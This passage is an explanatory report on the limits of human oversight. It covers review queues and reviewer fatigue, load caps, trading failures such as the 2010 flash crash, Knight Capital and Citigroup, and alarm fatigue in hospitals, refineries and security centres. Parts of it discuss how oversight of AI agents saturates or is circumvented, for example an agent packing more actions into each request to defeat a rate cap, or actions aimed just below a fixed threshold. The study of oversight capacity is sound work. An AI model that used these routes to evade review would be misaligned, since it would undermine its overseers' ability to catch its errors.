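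Suppose the insurer's reviewer, who can check 30 claims an hour, must receive 24 an hour when the system is working normally and 60 when it is unreliable. If the system is unreliable a fifth of the time, the average is 31.2 claims an hour, so no threshold that respects the reviewer's limit will work. If it is unreliable a tenth of the time, the average is 27.6 and the queue eventually clears. But a single eight-hour day of unreliable operation still leaves 240 claims waiting, and the reviewer, with normal spare capacity of six claims an hour, needs another 40 working hours to clear them. Even when the average is below the reviewer's limit, the insurer may catch up too late to help a claimant.

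*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which models content moderation in a similar way, points out that a backlog also delays moderation software in learning which posts it is misjudging, because the software learns from reviewers' verdicts.

Wang and Rachev assume that human review is perfect however long the queue gets. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead simulates a reviewer who tires. A program scores 125 actions of a coding agent and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the program sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best result in the simulation came from sending 64% of actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan states that this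 result follows from the assumed fatigue and that no real reviewers took part. The simulation therefore shows only that more review could make a system less safe if people tire in this way.

### Choosing what people read

These policies depend on the quality of the sorting. The insurer's system makes 1,200 decisions an hour, 12 of them wrong. If the insurer sends its reviewer the 24 that look riskiest, and these include half of the wrong ones, the reviewer can catch six errors an hour. A random selection of 24 would contain about one error every four hours. In this example, risk-based triage can catch about 25 times as many errors as random checking, even though the sorting misses half of them.

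The other six wrong decisions go out unread, and the insurer has little chance of noticing if the sorting gets worse. If the reviewer also read three claims an hour picked at random from the supposedly safe ones, they would find an error about once in 65 hours. Random checks are still worth keeping, partly because, as Bartolucci and Vivo warn, anyone who learns a fixed threshold can aim just below it.

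Two systems that are almost equally accurate can require different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An insurer choosing between two products should therefore compare how much review each needs to reach a given standard, as well as how often each is right.

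Software can also do some of the checking. If it checks a share m of the decisions and people have time to check a share h of the rest, *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives the total share checked as m + (1 − m) × h. With software checking 20% and people checking half of the remainder, the total is 60%. The formula assumes that the automated checks need no human follow-up, which may be optimistic. In a survey at a large multinational company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation between adopting AI code review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. The most overloaded developers may have been the keenest to adopt it, which would hide a benefit, but the survey provides no evidence that automated review has solved the problem.

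### Keeping the load within capacity

If sorting and automated checks still leave too much to read, an organisation can hire more reviewers or send them less. In Reid and colleagues' framework, the system slows down or pauses agents when reviewers are overloaded. They want the maximum load set separately for each level of risk and each period. They would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and have people review irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones.

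Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for overload combined with fading scrutiny, which can persist for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong. A short queue may mean that reviewers are coping or that they have stopped reading. Reid and colleagues would therefore also track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the system and how many planted errors they catch. The people running the test already know the right answer for planted errors, but for real past cases, experts must first establish it with plenty of time. The organisation can then compare the experts' answers with what reviewers decide at their normal pace to estimate how many errors they miss because of the workload.

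Such seeded-error tests take a long time to produce even a rough estimate. If the insurer plants 50 errors and its reviewer catches 40, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. With one planted error per 50 claims, a reviewer checking 27 claims an hour needs more than 90 hours to reach all 50 errors. Planted errors also tend to resemble mistakes the organisation already knows about, so a good score is weak evidence that reviewers would catch new kinds. And because people find common signals more easily than rare ones, planting many errors may make reviewers look more alert than they normally are.

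*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) turns the load limit into a formal cap for institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submitting easy. Naito measures load in hours, multiplying the number of submissions by the time each needs, because ten long patent applications can take more work than 50 short ones. An office might cap its examiners' combined review time at 100 hours a week and carry over unfinished work. It would set the cap by plotting past error rates against daily workload and staying below the point where errors begin to rise. It would then use seeded errors to detect any later decline in review quality.

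This cap protects the reviewers' time but doesn't shorten the queue. If submissions need 120 hours of review a week, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week and reaches 1,040 hours after a year. The office must also limit how much it accepts for review to keep the backlog bounded. Hiring helps for a while, but if demand grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff offsets only 2.6 years of growth.

The best evidence on whether a cap preserves the quality of review is indirect. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid on average. This makes it plausible that protecting the time for each case protects quality, but the research examined shrinking time, not a limit on intake. Naito has not calibrated the proposal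 or tried it anywhere, and its simulated benefit, a median of three extra years before load exceeds capacity, depends on assumed growth rates. Reid and colleagues suggest no numerical threshold and report no trial of their proposal.

People may also get around a cap. After the European Patent Office began charging more for applications with many claims (the numbered statements of what a patent covers), applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. An AI agent limited to 30 requests an hour could similarly pack more actions into each request, leaving the reviewer with as much to read as before.

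### Who waits?

Slowing a system shifts the burden of overload from the people harmed by its errors to the people waiting for its decisions. If the insurer capped all its decisions at 30 an hour, most claimants would wait for their money while the insurer kept it, so the insurer would have little reason to hire more reviewers. Paying approved claims at once and holding only the refusals for review would shorten the wait for most people and make the insurer pay for mistaken approvals. People whose claims were marked for refusal would still wait, but a reviewer would read each claim.

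In open-source software, the burden of checking often falls on reviewers, who may be volunteers. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers described low-effort, AI-generated pull requests from newcomers as a problem, including 25.9% who called them a major one. Limiting submissions per person shifts some of that burden back to the people who create the work. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month.

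Naito explores a harsher way to ration reviewers' attention, in which anyone whose submission exceeds the normal limits must wait in person at an office that checks their identity. If the basic wait were two hours, the author of a submission that scored eight times the threshold for length and complexity would wait 16 hours. Naito presents this only to show that such a rule is possible and does not recommend it, because it would be hardest on disabled people, people in remote areas and applicants from poor countries, while a wealthy company could pay others to wait. Naito would allow exemptions or a faster process for court cases and approvals in which delay itself can do harm.

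## What have failures in automated trading shown?

A trading firm can't hold each order until somebody has read it, because the price would have moved by then. Its programs send orders on their own, while staff watch the results and step in if something looks wrong. Exchanges record the time of every order and trade, so investigators can later work out what the programs did each second and compare it with what the staff knew.

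### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling when a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures at 2:32 pm New York time on 6 May 2010. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The price of the futures dropped by more than 5% within 14 minutes and was back at its 2:32 level by 3:08.

The US regulators for futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together. According to their joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues summarise in *The Flash Crash*, the program aimed to make up 9% of trading volume, regardless of price.

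Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb, because it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. On the three days before 6 May, an average of about 62,000 contracts changed hands in the 13.5 minutes after 2:32. At that pace, a program selling 9% of volume would have needed about three hours to sell 75,000 contracts. On 6 May, about 499,000 contracts changed hands in the same period, and the program sold 35,000 in 13 minutes.

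Much of this volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long. As prices fell, 16 such accounts bought about 154,000 contracts and sold about 152,000, adding only 1,400 to their combined holdings. Investors reducing their holdings sold about 84,000 more contracts than they bought. Investors building up holdings bought about 50,000 of these, and most of the rest went to opportunistic traders, who demanded a much lower price.

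Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. In the version published in 2017, they report that the traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This is good evidence that the traders didn't start the crash, but they may still have made it worse. By trading so much with one another, they raised the volume that set the pace of the selling program. The earlier slides also show that they followed their usual strategy faster than on the previous days.

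The last part of the fall took about a second. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), the chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, described it to a US Senate committee. Many traders had left stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. At 1,062 points, a stop order for 150 contracts pushed the price down to 1,060.25. That triggered more stop orders, which took the price to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts then drove it to 1,056, and there were more stop orders set at lower prices.

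At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted trading in E-minis for five seconds because stop orders had moved the price by 6 points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and three minutes later the price had reached 1,097.

Nobody could have worked out the cause of the crash during the five-second pause. People in Lu and colleagues' motorway experiment needed longer than that just to count the cars around them. If the pause helped, it was by interrupting the chain of stop orders and letting offers to buy accumulate. Duffy believed that it had worked as intended, and the timing supports him, although he was speaking for the company that ran it. Kirilenko and colleagues still listed how the pause worked among their open questions. A single crash can't show whether the pause helped, because nobody knows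 what the price would have done without it.

Individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Accenture, a consultancy, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the low in E-minis. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture's shares, but Duffy thought that orders had moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. The joint report also found that many trading firms' own systems had paused automatically so that staff could assess the risk. The pause was prudent for each firm, but some then stopped buying or offered much lower prices, which left the market with fewer buyers.

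Anyone with a screen could see the market fall on 6 May 2010, but explaining the fall took months. Five days later, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th*, Chilton (2010) was still urging his fellow regulators to find out what had happened. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full findings to 30 September, 147 days after the 36-minute crash. By June, more than 80% of American financial advisers in one survey already blamed the crash mainly on too much reliance on computers and high-frequency trading.

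Even the September findings were incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year, but how much his large orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

The people running the selling program were best placed to act at the time, because they could switch it off without understanding the whole market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that investigators singled out a firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. Its selling therefore continued for more than five minutes after the price turned. The firm, the fund manager Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades were disruptive.

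### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The function, called Power Peg, was part of the router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares already traded so that it could stop once the order was filled. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight moved this count to another part of the software in 2005 and never retested Power Peg.

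In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. On the eighth server, orders meant for the new code therefore started Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

At 8:01 am, a Knight system began sending staff automated emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled", the first sign of the fault. It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30 and the fault could do any harm. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

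When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. The monitoring screen didn't display that limit or sound an alarm when the account passed it, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large ones had come from. In Endsley's terms, they had perceived the problem but not comprehended it.

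Knight Capital's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made matters worse because the old Power Peg code then started running on those servers too.

The router ran for about 45 minutes. In its press release, the SEC (2013) said the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, but in its formal findings it gave 4 million as the number of completed trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

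Speed made the mistake more expensive but did not cause it. A clerk following the same faulty instruction at one order a second would have sent 2,700 orders in 45 minutes instead of millions. Speed did not cause the missed server, which a second technician might have noticed, or the unread emails. It also did not cause the $2 million limit to fail. Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders, and the unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

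An automatic limit could have stopped the router without anyone understanding Power Peg, and so could a rule telling staff to disconnect any system whose positions they cannot explain. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Unlike Wiener's factory owner, who did not know it was time to stop, Knight's staff could see early on that something was wrong. But they looked for the cause first, and the router kept trading in the meantime.

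Some caution is needed in using the SEC's findings to explain what people did. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on a blog about running large websites, argues that nobody should treat the SEC's document as a post-mortem. The SEC wrote it to establish that Knight had broken a rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. A list of missing safeguards does little to explain why the staff's choices made sense to them that morning. The SEC also did not report how many messages like the 97 emails staff received on ordinary days, so the emails may have been a less obvious warning then than they seem now.

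Knight had received a recent warning that its safeguards were weak. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but instructed the bank's software to sell $444 billion. The form had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index, each worth about $7,700. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. This account comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), in which Britain's two main financial regulators fined the bank about £61.6 million in total.

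| Time | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 08:48 | | The desk that monitored the bank's own orders was on leave and handed over to one that usually watched clients' orders |
| 08:54 | Created a sale of $444 billion across 349 shares | The trader checked one figure, which seemed right |
| 08:56 | Listed 711 warnings in one window and blocked $248 billion of the sale | The trader overrode the remaining warnings and confirmed a sale of $196 billion |
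| 08:56:40 | Began selling and raised 284 alerts in six seconds | The covering desk did not pass them on |
| About 09:01 | | With a European share index down by 4%, the covering desk was ringing colleagues and reading news reports to find out why |
| 09:07 | | The trader noticed an unexpected position on another screen |
| 09:10:30 | Stopped selling | The trader cancelled the sale after several attempts |
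| 09:31 | | A second monitoring team emailed the covering desk |

The trader checked the order's value before sending it. The software should have calculated this value by multiplying the number of units by the price of the index, but a data feed was down, so it used minus 1 as the price and displayed minus 58 million. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

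The window of warnings was little help to the trader. It showed 18 of the 711 lines at a time, and the trader could override the warnings without scrolling through the rest. Reading them all at two seconds a line would have taken almost 24 minutes. The PRA counted 65 "hard blocks", which traders could not override, among hundreds of "soft" warnings, which they could. The warning about the total size of the sale was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, did not show the size.

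One more window then displayed the correct total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This time the total was a single number on a short form, so bad layout is a weaker excuse. The notices don't establish why the trader missed it. The trader may have stopped reading such windows altogether, or felt sure of the figure they had already checked.

Citigroup's monitoring staff could see that the market was falling and knew that this needed an explanation, but they did not at first connect it with their own bank. The covering desk was answering clients' questions about the fall while Citigroup's own orders were selling into it. The other monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA. That team emailed 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale and, when nobody replied, followed up four hours later.

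The trader found the mistake by chance, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's side of the deal correctly. The screen should have shown that the bank stood to gain from a rise in share prices. Instead it showed a large and fast-growing position in the other direction, so the trader went back to the order and found the error. The order was not cancelled until three and a half minutes after the trader first looked at the screen.

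By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion that had reached its trading program. It eventually lost $48 million. The program had split the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, as traders commonly do to avoid moving the price. Other automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders as they were being carried out. The gradual schedule gave the trader 14 minutes to find the error while most of the sale could still be prevented, although it was not intended to help with supervision.

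A cap on total value would have stopped the entire sale at 08:56. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a cap since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. The FCA also criticised a control that suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

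The PRA also describes an error at the same bank in May 2018, when a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The software did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size, so staff dealt with alerts one after another. They sent part of the purchase again. They could have understood the alert about the rejected sale, but they reached it only after the market had closed. The unbalanced purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

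### Price moves that nobody can interrupt

Knight's staff had 45 minutes and Citigroup's had 14, but some price moves end before a person could begin to respond. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012, published in revised form in 2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for such moves. They counted every case in which a price fell at least ten times in a row, or rose at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total within a second and a half, and found 18,520.

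Johnson and colleagues argue that markets enter an "all-machine phase" in crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and rises shorter than 950 milliseconds. In their model, programs that must act this quickly can use only a few simple strategies, so many of them buy together or sell together, and the price jumps.

The price records alone cannot confirm this explanation, because they do not show who was trading. A single large order could also push a price down ten times in a few milliseconds, without many programs selling at once. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon argued in 2012 that many of these small crashes came from one type of order, which US rules allow to trade at successively worse prices on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such events across several years and found that the dominant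 role was played by liquidity, meaning how many shares people are offering to buy or sell near the current price. When there are few offers, even a moderate order can move the price a long way.

Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues (2018) used data that identified high-frequency traders to test how these firms traded during extreme price moves. On average, the firms dampened the moves by trading against them, and the study found little evidence that they caused them. But when several shares moved sharply at the same time, the firms on balance added to the pressure on prices. The study used ten-second intervals, which are too long to show what happens within half a second. The results are evidence against blaming fast traders for extreme moves in general, but they suggest that these firms are least helpful when trouble is widespread.

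### What the rules expect of human monitors

US law relies mainly on automatic limits. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011, a year before Knight's failure. Brokers must have controls that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

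A firm cannot meet this rule with human monitoring alone. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, lists reliance on human monitoring without automated alerts among the failings the SEC charged. Knight's monitoring tool also showed positions only after the trades that created them, so even someone watching it constantly would have been too late to block those trades.

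The EU's 2017 technical standard for firms that use trading algorithms requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk-control function to monitor it in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. The standard requires only a process for people to respond "as soon as possible".

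The Citigroup case shows how little a fast alert achieves by itself. The bank's software raised 284 alerts in six seconds, and none led anyone to stop the sale. The EU standard also allows five seconds before an alert must appear, and only automatic limits can help during that time. At its average rate, Knight's router would have completed about 7,400 trades in those five seconds.

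## Why do people stop responding to alarms, and what helps?

When a danger is rare, most alarms about it are false, even if the detector is good. Suppose a monitor makes 10,000 checks, and a danger is present in 1% of them. The monitor catches 95% of the dangers and sounds a false alarm in 5% of the safe checks. It sounds for 95 of the 100 dangers and for 495 of the 9,900 safe checks, so only about 16% of its alarms (95 of 590) are real.

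Because nearly all the cases a monitor checks are safe, cutting its false alarms greatly raises the share of alarms that are real, while making it more sensitive barely raises that share.

| Checks with a real danger | Dangers caught | False alarms in safe checks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
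| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 2% |

An alarm that is usually false can still be informative. In the first row, the chance of danger is 1% overall, 16% when the alarm sounds, and about 1 in 1,900 when it is silent.

Manufacturers have reason to accept false alarms, since people are more likely to blame them for a monitor that misses an event than for one that sounds too often. Görges (2011), in *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care*, notes that makers of intensive-care equipment choose default settings meant to avoid missing even one event, which leads to many false alarms.

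### When is it reasonable to ignore an alarm?

People learn how reliable an alarm is and adjust their responses to match. In laboratory experiments, many end up responding to alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be real, which psychologists call probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described this behavior for alarms in 1995.

If all alarms look alike, matching is a poor policy. Someone who answered a random 16% of the monitor's 590 alarms would reach about 15 of the 95 real dangers and waste 80 trips on false ones. Since every alarm has the same chance of being real, it makes sense to answer either all of them or none. A response is worthwhile when

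p × L > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the harm a response would prevent and C is the cost of responding. With p at 16%, people should respond whenever the harm is more than about six times the cost. A walk down the corridor to prevent a cardiac arrest easily passes this test. But C includes whatever the person has to leave undone, so it rises when a nurse is already treating somebody else, much as a long queue raises the cost of checking one more insurance claim.

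Ignoring most alarms is more reasonable when people can tell which ones are likely to be false. For example, a nurse who has just seen a patient start brushing their teeth has good reason to doubt a heart rhythm alarm, because the movement disturbs the signal. A low response rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless we also know which alarms people ignored.

### Alarms at the bedside

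Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco over 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one of their monitors about every four minutes.

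Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 heart rhythm alarms of six types and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with a weak heart signal in most of the recording leads produced 45% of these alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The false alarm rate varied widely by type: about a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes if untreated, were false, compared with 95% of those for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment in hospital.

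Even a correct alarm may not require any action. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device stopped each attack of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes lethal rhythm. Of the remaining 168 true alarms for this rhythm, 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, including three with do-not-resuscitate orders. In total, the monitors gave more than 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms for each of these 12 episodes.

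Some of the noise came from monitor settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. The monitor reported the irregular rhythm 15,296 times and the high rate 15,433 times, and averaged 211 alarms an hour over six days. A nurse could have changed the irregular rhythm alarm to a silent message and raised the heart rate limit to 150.

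Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured how nurses responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues had not. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, they filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They timed how long each nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after an alarm that might have been critical. Of the alarms about a child's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action.

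Nurses responded more slowly if the same child's equipment had recently given many alarms that needed no action.

| Such alarms in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times are estimates from a statistical model, and the raw figures for the ward are less consistent. The median response there was slightly faster in the highest group (8.3 minutes) than in the lowest (9.8). The difference came from the slowest responses. A quarter of the alarms in the highest group went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the lowest.

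The alarms may not have caused the delay. A very sick child produces more alarms and also more work, and the sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload. The groups with the most prior alarms contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. The nurses also knew they were being filmed, and four said this had made them respond faster.

The hospital's system gave nurses little help in choosing which alarms to answer. Most alarms sent a text message to the nurse's phone with the room number and the word "monitor", but no indication of what was wrong. In intensive care, 39% of oxygen alarms needed action, compared with 1% of heart-rate alarms, although 95% of the heart-rate alarms were technically correct. Nurses couldn't tell the two apart from the message, so they had to treat both as equally unreliable. If they had known which kind had sounded, they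 could have hurried to an oxygen alarm and finished another task before checking a heart-rate alarm.

### Load, repetition and wear

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alerts because the alerts are numerous, repetitive or unreliable. One possible mechanism is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal because it keeps recurring without consequence.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tried to separate these explanations using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinics' software gave them almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while clinicians overall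 accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year was associated with a further 10% drop. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders.

If the first of these associations is causal, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians accept. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. Adding one more per visit would increase reminders by 31%, but with a 30% lower acceptance rate, clinicians would accept about 8% fewer in total. However, clinicians who receive many reminders may differ in other ways. For instance, their patients may have several illnesses and less time to spare for a vaccination.

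To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues looked at six newly introduced reminders, expecting acceptance to start high and then fall. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in people over 65 followed this pattern, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season, which could explain the fall. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, however, and in 2012 Embi and Leonard found that doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Response may have fallen faster in that study because the alerts were meant to help researchers rather than to meet a patient's needs.

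How much a reader learns from an alert may matter more than how old the alert is. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug warning, and Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners' shorter training in pharmacology may be one reason. The study cannot show whether the rejected warnings were bad advice. Doctors often know things about a patient that the software doesn't, so rejecting some of the 99% was probably right.

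Self-reported fatigue is also an incomplete guide to whether staff still respond to alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 German nurses in early 2024 and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though a survey this small could easily miss one. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describes staff who felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Low reported fatigue could therefore make a hospital appear to have solved its problem when its staff had given up on the system. Permission prompts from AI agents carry the same risk, because people who have stopped reading them may feel no strain.

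Newer studies show large alarm loads outside the wealthy intensive-care units where most of the early research was done. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms from pulse and blood-oxygen monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Hospitals are also fitting ordinary patients with wearable sensors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from these sensors, and 30 of the studies reported mainly negative effects, including added work and interruptions. In some cases staff ignored the alarms or deliberately disabled them.

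The number of patients harmed is much harder to establish. Drew and colleagues cite a 2010 death in which monitors gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Investigating deaths doesn't show how often staff ignore an alarm and no harm follows, however. Bonafide and colleagues observed too few emergencies to link slow responses to injury.

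### An alarm flood at Milford Haven

A correct alarm can also go unanswered because too many others arrive with it. On 24 July 1994, a lightning strike disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators tried to keep the plant running, and hours later an explosion injured 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel and could not get out. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the screens gave no overview of the process, and the operators responded less effectively because there were too many alarms. HSE also criticised the attempt to keep the unit running when the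 operators should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have helped them find the blockage, but a rule to shut down an unstable unit would have protected them even if they never found it. A rule to disconnect the router would have protected Knight Capital in the same way.

One fault in a refinery can push dozens of temperatures, pressures and levels past their limits, and each alarm may correctly report a consequence of that fault, so better detectors alone would not have prevented this overload. Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002) attributes the overload partly to the cautious safety culture that grew up after the 1974 explosion at Flixborough. Engineers can usually justify each additional alarm on its own, even when the alarms together are too many for operators to handle.

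Two documents now guide the design of industrial alarm systems. EEMUA 191, first published in 1999 by an association of companies that run industrial plants, rates fewer than one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for an operator during normal operation. It rates up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. ISA-18.2, a 2009 standard from the International Society of Automation, gives about 150 alarms a day as probably acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It defines an alarm flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes, and recommends that a plant spend less than 1% of its time in floods.

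Plants need a separate flood limit because 150 alarms a day meet the daily target even if all 150 arrive within ten minutes, which no operator could handle.

These numbers rest mainly on studies of working plants and on the judgement of operators and engineers. HSE commissioned research by Bransby and Jenkinson, published in 1998, on alarm systems at refineries, chemical works and power stations. The thresholds are therefore useful rules of thumb, not measured points at which people begin to miss alarms. The right limit also depends on how long each alarm takes to handle. If an operator needs five minutes for each, one alarm every ten minutes takes up half their time, and two take up all of it.

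Hospitals far exceed these limits. Each occupied bed in the San Francisco units averaged 187 audible alarms a day, more than the comfortable daily total for an operator's entire job under ISA-18.2. The comparison is rough because a nurse can dismiss many bedside alarms at a glance, while a refinery alarm is supposed to require a decision.

### Security alerts

Analysts in security operations centres examine alerts from software that looks for attacks on company computer networks. Attacks are so rare among ordinary network events that most alerts can be false even when the software is accurate. If a company checks a million events a day and ten are malicious, software that catches all ten and misjudges only one harmless event in a thousand still produces about 1,000 false alerts, which is roughly 99% of its total.

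*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. The 99% is an analyst's impression, not a count of alerts. Many of the alerts that analysts called false had detected what they were designed to detect, but the cause was harmless, such as an administrator using a tool that attackers also use. These resemble the heart-rate alarms in Philadelphia that were correct but needed no action. To dismiss such security alerts, analysts need to know what is normal at their own company, and a more precise detector does not necessarily provide that knowledge.

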